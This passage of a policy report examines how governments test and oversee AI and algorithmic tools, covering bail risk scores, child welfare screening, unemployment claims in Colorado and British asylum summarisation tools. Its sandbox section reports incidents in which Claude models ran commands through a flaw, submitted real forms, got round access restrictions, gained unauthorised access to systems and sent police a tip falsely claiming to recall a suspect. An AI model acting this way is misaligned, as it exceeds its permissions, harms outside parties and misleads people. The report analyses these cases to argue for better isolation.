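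*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, confirms that the assessment changed commissioners' decisions without changing the results. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, commissioners used signature bonds in 45% of cases when they had the assessment and 58% when they did not. Among all defendants, 28% of those whose commissioners had the assessment committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% of the rest. The report found no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness either.

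Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. First, the score did not separate risky people from safe ones very well, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. Second, bail itself hardly affected behaviour. They estimate that the choice between a signature bond and bail would change what only about 5% of arrested people did. If so, even a perfect score and a perfect reviewer would have achieved little, and an agency could spend years improving human review without noticing that the decision makes little difference.

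### Records of real overrides

Outside trials, agencies can at least count how often staff reject a tool's output. In 2014, Polish job centres began using a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups based on their answers to a series of questions. Each person's group determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Poland dropped the system in 2019, after the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

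The low override rate limits how many errors the clerks can have corrected, though it doesn't prove they were careless. Every correction is an override, so if clerks changed 1% of results and the system was wrong in 10% of cases, they corrected at most a tenth of its errors.

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County were more willing to disagree with their tool. They answer hotline calls and decide whether to send someone to investigate. Since August 2016, they have also seen the county's risk score, which runs from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home reaches 18, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

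A technical fault then caused some database queries to wrongly return zeros, so the tool left out parts of some families' histories and displayed the wrong scores. The county found the fault and let De-Arteaga and colleagues study it. They compared the scores that workers saw with the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report* (October 2020), which summarises the research, adds that workers used their experience and outside information to investigate cases with low displayed scores.

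The workers were well placed to catch errors because they had listened to the caller and could look up the family's records. A score that ignored a parent's history would not have matched what they knew. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the research is weaker evidence of how workers would cope with a badly broken tool. The research also measured agreement with the score the tool should have shown, which is only a forecast.

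Polish clerks and American hotline workers differ too much for a fair comparison. Still, the Allegheny result fits Preece and colleagues' point that people can know things outside a machine's scope.

### Reviewing what a language model writes

Nearly all of this evidence concerns scores or simple suggestions. Agencies now want people to check summaries, draft decisions and chains of actions, and researchers have studied this kind of checking far less.

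Ben-Michael and colleagues ran one small test of a language model on the Dane County cases. They gave Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in 2024, the information behind the risk scores and asked whether each person should be released or have to post bail. In their published prompt, they told the model to act as a Dane County judge and weigh the risk of unnecessary jail against the risk of crime. Llama 3 would have required bail unnecessarily much more often than the judges did, and it made more errors overall.

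That result is already outdated because Llama 3 is far weaker than current models. The model also had only one attempt at each case, without hearing the lawyers or receiving feedback on earlier decisions. No judge saw its answers, so the test can't show whether a judge would catch its mistakes.

Officials may review drafts better or worse than they review scores. A draft that cites a payslip from March gives the official something to check, but its reasons may be persuasive even when they are wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research on Facebook's news feed in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct.

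Reviewers probably find omissions harder to catch than false statements. A careful reader may spot a wrong date in the summary of an asylum interview but miss a threat that the summary leaves out. The aircraft experiment could not measure whether people catch omissions, because participants could revise their answers only after receiving a suggestion. A trial that counts only the false statements officials catch could overstate how well they review.

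### The case against oversight rules

Most rules that require human review assume that it works. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that people must keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the research gives little support to any of these three approaches.

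In some of Green's examples, people accepted too many of a system's outputs. London police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong match. In other examples, people overrode the system in harmful ways. Judges in several American jurisdictions often rejected recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Giving these judges more freedom to override would have raised both w and c.

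Green then argues that oversight rules also do harm by legitimising flawed tools. An agency can answer almost any complaint about an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The supreme courts of Wisconsin and Indiana accepted the use of risk scores in sentencing partly because judges kept their discretion. Allegheny County similarly defended its tool, saying it had few if any unintended ill effects because workers were willing to use their own judgement. When something goes wrong, the worker who approved the output takes the blame instead of the vendor and the managers who chose the tool.

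The first part of the argument is too sweeping, because human review evidently helps in some places. In Dane County, judges did better than the score would have done alone, and Green acknowledges that workers in Allegheny overrode many errors. But review can still have the legitimising effect when nobody checks whether it works before relying on it, which is common. The US Department of Homeland Security, for instance, says it doesn't fully rely on its surveillance tools, but this is hard to assess without figures on what staff do with the output.

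A requirement that officials approve each action is harder to apply to AI agents, which, as Gardhouse and colleagues noted, developers build to work largely without people. Suppose an agent takes 12 actions on each case, such as looking up a record or sending a letter, and an official is responsible for 40 cases a day. The official would have to approve 480 actions, or one a minute for eight hours. Probably the official would approve them unread, or the agency would drop the requirement.

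Reviewing only an AI agent's final result takes less time than checking every action, but it can miss an early mistake. If each action is right 99% of the time and any mistake makes the result wrong, an agent that takes 12 actions gets about 89% of cases right. The agent might open the wrong person's record in its second action because the names match, and everything that follows could still look consistent. An agency can reduce the review work by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as stopping a payment. The official approving the action would still need to see the earlier actions that led to it.

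### Ways to make review work

Those who want to keep human review argue that agencies have mostly done it badly. They usually suggest training, and the West Point results give that some support. The cadets paid attention to how well tested their adviser was, so an agency could tell staff how often a tool has failed on similar cases. A general warning not to trust AI too much could backfire.

Reviewers also need time. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite older experiments in which complicated tasks and time pressure made people rely more on automated advice, which is likely to be worst in an emergency. An agency with 100,000 cases a year needs about ten full-time staff if each review takes ten minutes, and about 31 if a proper review takes half an hour. If it cuts staff because AI has made them more productive, it may leave too little time for proper review.

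Changing what reviewers see may cost less. In the aircraft experiment, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, so they could compare the two. Many agencies instead show reviewers the recommendation as soon as they open a case. Asking reviewers for a provisional judgement first would slow the work, but an agency could do it in a random sample of cases to learn how often the recommendation changes their minds. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people check the output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

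*Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) applies the same thinking to fraud detection in US federal agencies. Ugale, who directs the non-profit Program Integrity Alliance, considers it predictable that staff under pressure will rely on a risk score or look for familiar kinds of fraud. Pilots and audits should therefore examine how staff use a tool as well as how accurate it is. This follows from the formula, because accuracy figures give an agency only e. To estimate c and w, the agency has to know what reviewers changed and establish the right answer in enough cases to judge those changes.

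Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and to show from research that the planned form of human review works. The agency would publish this justification, and could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic body had approved it. If an algorithm is untrustworthy or violates people's rights, adding a human reviewer would not make it acceptable.

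This is a better safeguard than merely requiring a signature, but Green's proposal leaves one difficulty. The best evidence about reviewers comes from watching them use the tool on real cases, which an agency can't do before it is allowed to use the tool. A limited trial would solve this, provided the agency waits for the result. Dane County ran such a trial but did not wait. In a December 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that the county would provide the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The final report, which found that the assessment had no measurable effect on crime, court attendance or time in jail, came out four years later.

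## How agencies test automation before giving it more authority

Dane County tested its risk score on people whose freedom depended on the result. Most agencies can start more safely by trying a system on old files or running it alongside officials without acting on its output. These tests leave some questions unanswered, so an agency that wants to give AI more authority will eventually have to use it in some real cases, where its mistakes can affect people.

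### Tests on past cases

A test on past cases shows whether a system would have reached the same conclusions as people who worked from the same files. It harms nobody, and the agency can repeat it whenever the model changes.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. Caseworkers there agree on a plan of activities with each family, such as anger management for a father, and then write a note about every visit, call and email. The researchers asked Llama 3.1, a small open model that ran on local computers, whether each note showed progress on an activity in the plan. One researcher read all 6,031 notes from 100 families and answered the same question.

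Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. It is 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.604 for cases that lasted up to 145 days, 0.402 for those of 233 to 387 days, and 0.470 for the longest cases. If both raters marked half the notes as relevant, a kappa of 0.6 would mean they agreed on 80% of the notes, and a kappa of 0.4 would mean 70%.

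The agency was particularly interested in the longest cases, where the model did worse than in short ones. Families in the longest cases often had court proceedings or children living away from home, and new problems arose that the plan did not cover. An average over all 100 families would have hidden this weakness. Current models are far more capable than Llama 3.1, so the scores are out of date, but an agency testing a newer model would still need separate results for its hardest cases.

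Past decisions can also be a bad standard. Michigan's fraud investigators averaged wages over a quarter, so a model that matched them perfectly would have repeated that mistake and scored very well. Old files also don't cover situations that haven't arisen yet, which is one reason governments run crisis exercises.

### Benchmarks for AI agents

An agency that has not built its own test may look at benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI systems. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, searched for benchmarks that would tell a government whether an AI agent suits its work. They drew their requirements from research on public administration:

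- The tasks form a process, so that later steps depend on earlier ones.
- The tasks are realistic, and so is the mix of tasks.
- The tasks occur in the public sector or face the same legal demands.
- The results include the cost of running the agent.
- The results include a measure of fairness, such as whether the agent works equally well in different languages.

The researchers used a language model to sort more than 1,300 papers, after comparing its judgements with their own on a sample of 54. No benchmark met all the requirements. Only eight tested a process specific to the public sector, in fields such as court administration, logistics and security. About 21% of the papers reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness, but only one reported both.

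The count of eight is uncertain. The language model's labels often differed from the researchers' labels on what counted as a process, and the model classed fewer papers as relevant to the public sector than the researchers did. The main finding is more certain, because the labels matched well on which papers reported cost and fairness, and only one paper could have met both criteria.

The requirements are demanding, and a benchmark that misses some of them can still be useful. For example, one that ignores cost may show whether an agent can fill in a form correctly. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest treating each missing requirement as a limit on what an agency can learn from a score. A good score on somebody else's tasks is then a reason for an agency to start testing on its own files.

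### Sandboxes and why they need isolation

A sandbox is a restricted setting in which an agency can test a system without affecting real cases. Unlike a test of the model alone, it lets staff try the tool on real records. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that the researchers built with Colorado's labour department and the US Department of Labor to test AI on unemployment claims. It ran inside the state's secure computer system, and no claimant's record left that system, so the researchers could use only open models that they could run there. They trained a small version of Llama 3 to draft follow-up questions for claimants and employers.

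The Colorado sandbox was mainly meant to stop personal data from leaking. That was enough for a model that only wrote text, but an agent that can browse the web, submit forms and run commands can affect people outside the test.

In October, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, in which it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged that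 the cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Isolation can also fail by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed one of the four incidents, which had happened in January. The company found it only after identifying more transcripts in August.

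The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem with internet access that it had deliberately enabled in its cybersecurity tests. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

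Those cybersecurity tests asked models to break into computers, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, so the rate of 9 in 43 can't predict what an agent would do in a benefits office. But an agent can fill in a police tip form without hacking anything. An agency testing an agent should block outgoing connections at the network, give the agent copies of records and fake accounts, and replace email and payment systems with dummies that log what the agent tries to do. Telling an agent that it is in a simulation does not isolate it and might make it less careful.

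### Shadow trials

In a shadow trial, an AI system decides current cases, but its decisions never take effect. Staff record them and compare them with officials' decisions. This is the most direct safe test of whether the system could decide alone. The cases are tested as they arrive, with missing documents and recent changes in the law, and staff measure the AI's output without corrections by officials.

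No government agency appears to have published a full shadow trial of AI decisions on individual cases. The Colorado researchers came closest, because they asked reviewers to judge some drafts the model wrote without help. But the model drafted questions about old claims and did not decide who should receive benefits.

Comparing the AI's answers with those of officials isn't enough to establish its accuracy. When they disagree, a reviewer has to work out who was right, preferably without knowing which answer came from the AI. Reviewers should also check a random sample of cases in which the AI and the officials agree, since both may have made the same mistake.

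A shadow trial suits a system that reads a complete file and gives an answer. It works less well for an agent that writes to an employer and then uses the reply. The agent can't send the letter during the trial, so nobody learns how the employer would have answered or what the agent would have done next.

### Comparison-group and randomised trials

An agency has to let staff use a tool to find out how they work with it. In a comparison-group trial, the agency compares the results of staff who use the tool with those of similar staff who don't. It is hard to be sure the groups are similar. If keen volunteers get the tool first, they may work faster than their colleagues whether or not it helps.

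Accidental differences in access to a tool sometimes allow a better comparison than differences chosen by a manager. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large US county that gave child protection staff a risk model to help them screen reports of abuse or neglect. Access to the model varied because of a technical constraint in the county's case management system. Such a constraint is less likely to favour the ablest staff than a manager's choice would be, though it may still have affected some kinds of case more than others.

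A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance, so the groups with and without it should otherwise differ only by luck. Dane County's trial did this in live bail hearings.

Agencies can run randomised trials on past cases instead of live ones. In Colorado, eight adjudicators, the officials who decide unemployment claims, worked through past claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each alternated between weeks with and without an AI tool that suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions, in a randomly chosen order. Six quality reviewers and managers then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim without knowing how each had been produced.

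| Comparison | Reviewers' preference | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, or the questionnaire the department originally sent | AI 54%, original 31% | 90 |
| Adjudicator in the trial without AI, or the original | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% | 105 |
| Adjudicator with AI, or adjudicator without | No clear difference | 750 |
| Adjudicator with AI, or AI alone | Adjudicator with AI, by a clear margin | 202 |

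If the department had compared the AI only with its old questionnaires, it would have looked like an improvement, although 90 comparisons were too few to rule out chance. The second row shows that adjudicators in the trial also beat the old questionnaires without any AI. Magesh and colleagues suggest that these adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, that they had a clearer screen and no backlog, or that they took more care because they knew they were in a trial. If the clearer screen made the difference, the department could get much of the benefit without a language model.

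User satisfaction was an equally poor guide. All eight adjudicators called the tool useful and half thought it saved time, but it cut the average drafting time by only four seconds, which could have been chance. The reviewers did prefer AI-assisted drafts from adjudicators who said the tool often suggested topics they would otherwise have missed. That could matter for training new staff, but there were only two such adjudicators.

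Even a good randomised trial supports only narrow conclusions. Colorado's managers chose the eight adjudicators, who may not represent their colleagues, and the trial did not follow claims through to a payment or an appeal. A trial can also find no benefit because staff ignore the tool, as happened in an early pilot at an employment service, where caseworkers largely disregarded recommendations about which programme would help a jobseeker. That does not explain the Colorado result, because adjudicators there discarded only 1% of the drafts entirely.

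### Limited release with monitoring

A limited release lets the system make real decisions for a small, defined group of cases while the agency watches the results. It can reveal problems that earlier tests can't, because people now respond to the decisions. For example, applicants may learn which phrases lead to approval, or fail to understand their decision letters. The release may still end before rare errors or slowly developing harms appear.

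Agencies often monitor quality with a dip sample, in which someone checks a small selection of completed work. A small sample can easily miss a problem. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain no errors about 60% of the time. The Swedish transport agency stopped checking learner's permits because it never found an error. Before making that decision, it would have needed to consider how many errors its sample could have missed.

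An agency that releases a system as a test also has to limit who can use it or which topics it covers. *To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, discusses New York City's business chatbot. The city released it to the public in October 2023. By March 2025, its website carried a disclaimer that the technology was still being tested and sometimes gave inaccurate information. Calling the release a test did not protect business owners who followed the chatbot's advice. A safer release would have restricted the chatbot to a few hundred businesses, or to topics on which city staff had checked its answers.

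### Why small trials cannot justify full automation

A trial without a serious error is reassuring, but how much it proves depends on its size. Suppose a system makes a serious error with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no serious errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

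When p is small, the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives np ≈ 3, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

| Cases without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors this allows in 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But an agency that has tested 300 cases without a serious error can't rule out that the system would seriously harm 1,000 people in its next 100,000 decisions. If the trial contains one serious error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 cases.

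The calculation is also optimistic in several ways. Errors are often not independent, because a system that misreads one self-employed person's accounts may misread them all. If only six of the 300 applicants were self-employed, six correct answers leave an upper bound of 39% for that group. (The shortcut 3/n is inaccurate for such small numbers, so this uses the full equation.)

The reviewers must also be able to recognise an error. If they notice only half of the serious errors, finding none in 300 cases gives an upper bound of about 2% on the serious error rate. The result applies only to the version the agency tested. A new model may be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled, so the agency can't simply add the new model's error-free cases to the old model's total.

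The same arithmetic applies to a shadow trial in which the AI and officials agree on 9,400 of 10,000 cases. Experts resolve the 600 disagreements and check 300 of the agreements. If they find no errors in those 300, up to 1% of all the agreements, or 94 cases, could still contain an error that the AI and the official shared.

Officials make serious errors too. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 40% of decisions in a federal workers' compensation programme were wrong, and that 44% of refusals of food assistance were incorrect. If officials err in 20% of cases, even 300 automated decisions without an error would be strong evidence that the system does better. Comparing two good decision-makers takes far more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%, an agency would need about 2,300 cases in each group.

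Before the trial, an agency should measure its officials' error rate and group errors by how much harm they do, because a system could make fewer mistakes overall than they do and still wrongly cut off more people's only income.

### Testing an adviser and testing a decider

Most published trials test AI as an adviser, so their results are not direct evidence for full automation, even when the trials are large and well designed.

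Suppose officials using an AI tool make errors in 2% of cases. The tool might be wrong in 2% of cases, with officials accepting everything it produces. Or it might be wrong in 10% of cases, with officials correcting four-fifths of its errors and introducing none of their own. A trial of assisted staff would show the same error rate either way. If the agency then removed the officials, the error rate would stay at 2% with the first tool but rise to 10% with the second.

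Time savings are even weaker evidence of accuracy. Staff reportedly saved time in British pilots of AI in asylum work, but a tool can save an official twenty minutes and still make errors that the official has to correct. A large saving could even be a warning sign if officials saved the time by checking less.

An agency can learn more from an adviser trial by keeping the AI's original output and having reviewers judge it separately from the official's final version. In Colorado, reviewers clearly preferred the drafts adjudicators had edited to the model's unedited ones, and adjudicators used the model's first draft unchanged only 22% of the time. The adjudicators were improving the drafts, so removing them would probably have made the questionnaires worse. It is less clear whether the AI alone would do worse than adjudicators working under a backlog, given the first row of the results above.

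### Evidence for each increase in authority

An agency can automate some cases while AI only advises on the rest. It can then increase the system's authority gradually, requiring stronger evidence each time. The following steps are one reasonable sequence, assuming the law permits each one.

| Increase in authority | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|
| Some staff see the AI's output in live cases | Results on past cases, including separate results for difficult ones, and a list of known failures |
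| Staff use it routinely | A randomised trial, or a good comparison group, in which assisted decisions are at least as accurate as unassisted ones |
| The system approves simple claims alone | A shadow trial of those claims, large enough for the error rate the agency will accept, followed by a capped release with random checks |
| The system refuses claims or stops payments alone | A separate shadow trial of refusals, results for the groups most at risk, and evidence that people can get a wrong refusal reversed quickly |
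| An agent acts across several systems | Isolated tests of whole sequences of actions, strict limits on its permissions, and evidence that staff can undo what it does |

Agencies need to test refusals separately because accuracy on approvals is weak evidence of accuracy on refusals. A system that correctly approves 3,000 straightforward claims may never have had to assess whether an unusual reason for leaving a job was good enough. Claimants in such cases also have more to lose from a mistake.

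Magesh and colleagues also recommend proceeding in stages and continuing to evaluate after release, because even a careful sandbox trial can't reproduce normal working conditions. The speed and average quality results from their own trial would not justify routine use, but they might support a further trial with newly hired adjudicators, who could benefit more.

### Momentum and stopping rules

Critics of pilots worry that agencies treat them as the first stage of adoption. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many state leaders accept claims about AI's benefits and plan how to introduce it before deciding whether to use it. By 2024, 59% of state and local government employees in a survey it cites said their agency had made an AI application available.

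Srinivasan and Laird describe three sources of pressure: agencies are short of resources, vendors market AI heavily, and governments order agencies to modernise. A pilot can add to this pressure, because stopping looks like failure once an agency has signed a contract, trained its staff and announced a trial. Dane County, for instance, kept its risk assessment without waiting for the final report.

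Good publicity can have a similar effect. The Colorado pilot won a national AI in Action Award, according to Arnold Ventures' *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*. Arnold Ventures funded the work and presents it as an example of testing whether AI helps. Such testing deserves a prize, but an official who hears only about the award could easily conclude that the tool worked.

The usual advice for limiting momentum is to decide in advance what would make the agency stop. Srinivasan and Laird recommend setting measurable goals and baselines before choosing a solution, considering options that don't use AI, and adopting "no-go criteria" that rule a system out. They also want agencies to reconsider the decision throughout development, even after initial approval.

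A stopping rule works best as a specific number, which leaves little room for argument. For example, an agency that will accept one serious error in 1,000 decisions could agree to suspend a new system if reviewers find four or more in the first 1,000. It would then suspend a system with the acceptable error rate about 2% of the time, through bad luck, and a system with ten times that rate about 99% of the time. These figures assume that reviewers check all 1,000 decisions and recognise every serious error.

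Such a rule is useful only if someone will enforce it, and the manager who championed the tool is a poor choice for that role. Publishing the rule before the trial would make it harder to change quietly afterwards. The agency also needs enough trained officials to take the work back. If it has already cut those jobs because it expects the system to succeed, it may be unable to stop using the system when the rule requires it.

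## A trial followed into use: AI in British asylum decisions

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested two AI tools for asylum work in 2024 and has since given both to all its asylum caseworkers. It published an evaluation of the pilots, and MPs, campaigners and lawyers have obtained some facts about what happened afterwards. Outsiders can therefore compare the pilots with routine use, although the records of routine use are much less detailed.

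### The two tools

A person who claims asylum in the UK normally has a long interview, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. A caseworker, who may not be the interviewer, then decides whether the person has a well-founded fear of persecution. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes one tool that summarises the transcript and another, with a chat interface, that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in the countries people have fled. Both use GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*.

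Neither tool recommends granting or refusing asylum. The Home Office says it designed them to keep a human in the loop, so that a caseworker can't decide a claim with either tool alone. Users of the search tool have to open the full country note, and the designers limited the tool's functions to keep caseworkers from relying on it too much.

The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a statement had to search up to 50 pages for its source, and some users said this took up most of the time the summaries saved them.

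### What the pilots found

Both pilots were comparison-group trials.

| | Summarisation tool | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2024) | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
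| Survey responses used | 26 of 60 | 39 of 50 |
| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The summary tool's 23-minute saving cut the time spent reviewing the transcript by 32%, which implies that the review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while the caseworker wrote the decision. The two tools' savings add up to about an hour per case, but the Home Office piloted the tools in different units and did not test them together.

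Technical specialists checked each summary before a caseworker saw it. They withdrew 9% of the summaries because they were inaccurate or missing information, and those cases went ahead without a summary. Of the 26 caseworkers who answered the survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% (about six people) were not fully confident in it.

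The Home Office reviewed a dip sample of decisions from each group to see whether the tools had affected them, and recorded the results in Calibre, its quality assurance system. Assessors upheld a similar proportion of decisions with and without the tools, and attributed none of the faults they found to the summaries. The Home Office concluded that neither tool had affected the quality of decisions.

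### Why the results were weak evidence

The Home Office acknowledged several limits to the evaluation. It chose units that were available to take part, so they may not represent the rest. Caseworkers logged their own times, knowing that the tool was meant to save time. The second survey about summaries drew only six responses, which the evaluation left out.

The specialists' check is a more serious problem for applying the results to routine use. The 23-minute saving was measured among caseworkers who received only summaries that a specialist had already approved, and it doesn't appear to include the specialists' time. If long or confused interviews produced more faulty summaries, withdrawing those cases would also have left the test group with easier work than the comparison group.

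The finding on quality rules out only a very large effect. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports quality scores for the Home Office's main adult asylum units. Assessors scored 51% of sampled decisions as satisfactory in the year to March 2025, which includes the whole pilot period. If they had checked every case logged in the summarisation pilot, with only 95 comparison cases, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 51% to about 35%, and would probably have missed a much smaller one. They checked only a sample, and the evaluation doesn't give its size.

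Calibre scores may also be unreliable. For the year to October 2025, inspectors calculated from the records that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's analysis gave 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. When senior caseworkers checked the technical specialists' assessments of decisions, they found only 38% satisfactory.

The Home Office also interviewed 11 users of the summarisation tool about the risk of relying on it too much, and none felt that a summary had influenced a decision. Their answers are poor evidence about automation bias, because people may not notice it in themselves. The Home Office could have tested for it directly by giving caseworkers some of the faulty summaries on closed cases and counting how many they caught. Instead, the specialists removed those summaries, which protected claimants but left the Home Office with no measure of how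 well caseworkers catch errors.

### From pilot to routine use

The search tool reached all asylum units in July 2025. That month, the Home Office raised caseworkers' productivity targets, although none of its main units was meeting its quality target. Tuckett's inspectors surveyed staff that summer, and 84% of the 252 caseworkers who answered said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work over its quality. In a year, 42% of caseworkers left, most of them after about 11 months. Many caseworkers were new and under pressure to finish, so they might have been less likely to read the whole transcript after a summary than an experienced caseworker with time to spare.

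In the same survey, 38% of caseworkers had used the search tool, and another 15% of all respondents had used other AI tools. About 137 respondents gave an opinion on whether the AI tools they had used made them more productive; about 40% of them agreed and 28% disagreed. This is much less impressive than a saving of 37 minutes a case, but the question covered every AI tool they had used, and the search tool was new to most units. Inspectors also found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, which managers said they had dealt with. Staff may therefore use AI tools without limits even when their agency has carefully limited the one it approved.

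The summarisation tool went to all caseworkers in April 2026. Earlier that spring, the Home Office had said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* that specialists were still testing the search tool after its release. It also said that it logged every question caseworkers asked and planned further evaluations of the summarisation tool.

That month, an MP asked what the department was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Alex Norris, then the minister for border security and asylum, replied in a written answer to Parliament, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), that the tool was designed with a human in the loop and that caseworkers could not use it to decide a claim. During the pilot, the safeguard had been a specialist who read each summary before it reached a caseworker.

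### The 45 failures in 203 summaries

Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, draws on a freedom of information release to report that the Home Office had specialists check 203 summaries after the rollout. Of these, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The Electronic Immigration Network, a news and information service, gives the same total and percentage in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, but both accounts probably rely on the same release, so neither independently confirms the other.

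The passes and failures do not account for 19 summaries. Any summary that fails, or that a specialist flags, goes to a second review, so the 19 may have been flagged but not failed. Specialists had given 56 summaries a second review and failed 30 of them, or 15% of the original 203.

Open Rights Group called the 15% and 22% figures significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, but specialists weren't counting the same thing in both periods, so the figures aren't directly comparable. If they were, chance alone would be very unlikely to explain the rise to 22%, while the rise to 15% would be only just outside what chance would usually produce. This calculation assumes that the pilot's 334 logged cases were the 91% of summaries that passed, which would mean specialists withdrew about 33 of 367.

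In the pilot, summaries were withdrawn for inaccuracy or missing information. The newer marking form has five criteria, and a summary fails only if the specialist finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it a score of 2 or below for consistency with the facts. Another criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a poor score for relevance can't make a summary fail.

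Suppose a summary is accurate but leaves out an arrest the claimant described. A specialist in the pilot should have withdrawn it. Under the newer form, it could pass unless the specialist decided that the omission made it useless for getting to know the case. An accurate but rambling summary might have passed in the pilot but fail under the newer form. Because the newer standard is looser in one respect and possibly stricter in another, the figures can't show whether the tool got worse. They do show that Home Office specialists, using their own standard, rejected a substantial share of the summaries they checked.

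If the specialists picked the 203 summaries at random, the first-stage failure rate for all summaries in that period was probably between 17% and 28%. If they focused on difficult interviews or summaries that already looked doubtful, the overall rate could be lower.

The best-known figure from Open Rights Group's October 2026 findings is that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries between April and July. That is 203 summaries divided by about 70,000, an estimate of the cases the Home Office handled in those four months. Some of those cases may not have produced a summary, so the true share could be higher. The share is also less informative than it sounds, because a random sample of 203 measures a failure rate almost equally well whether there are 7,000 summaries or 70,000.

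Checking a small sample doesn't protect people whose summaries fall outside it. At a failure rate of 15 to 22%, caseworkers would receive between 150 and 220 summaries in every 1,000 with faults serious enough for a specialist to reject them. A faulty summary doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision, because the caseworker may notice the fault by checking the transcript. But caseworkers may not often notice faults, or may not report them. Illingworth found that the inbox for reporting problems received seven reports in four months, while specialists found 45 failures in 203 summaries.

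The search tool was checked even less. The pilot measured only whether users trusted it, and 79% of survey respondents said they were confident that it represented the country notes accurately. Nobody has published an objective error rate for it. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, confirmed in August that testing of the tool had stopped, EIN reports.

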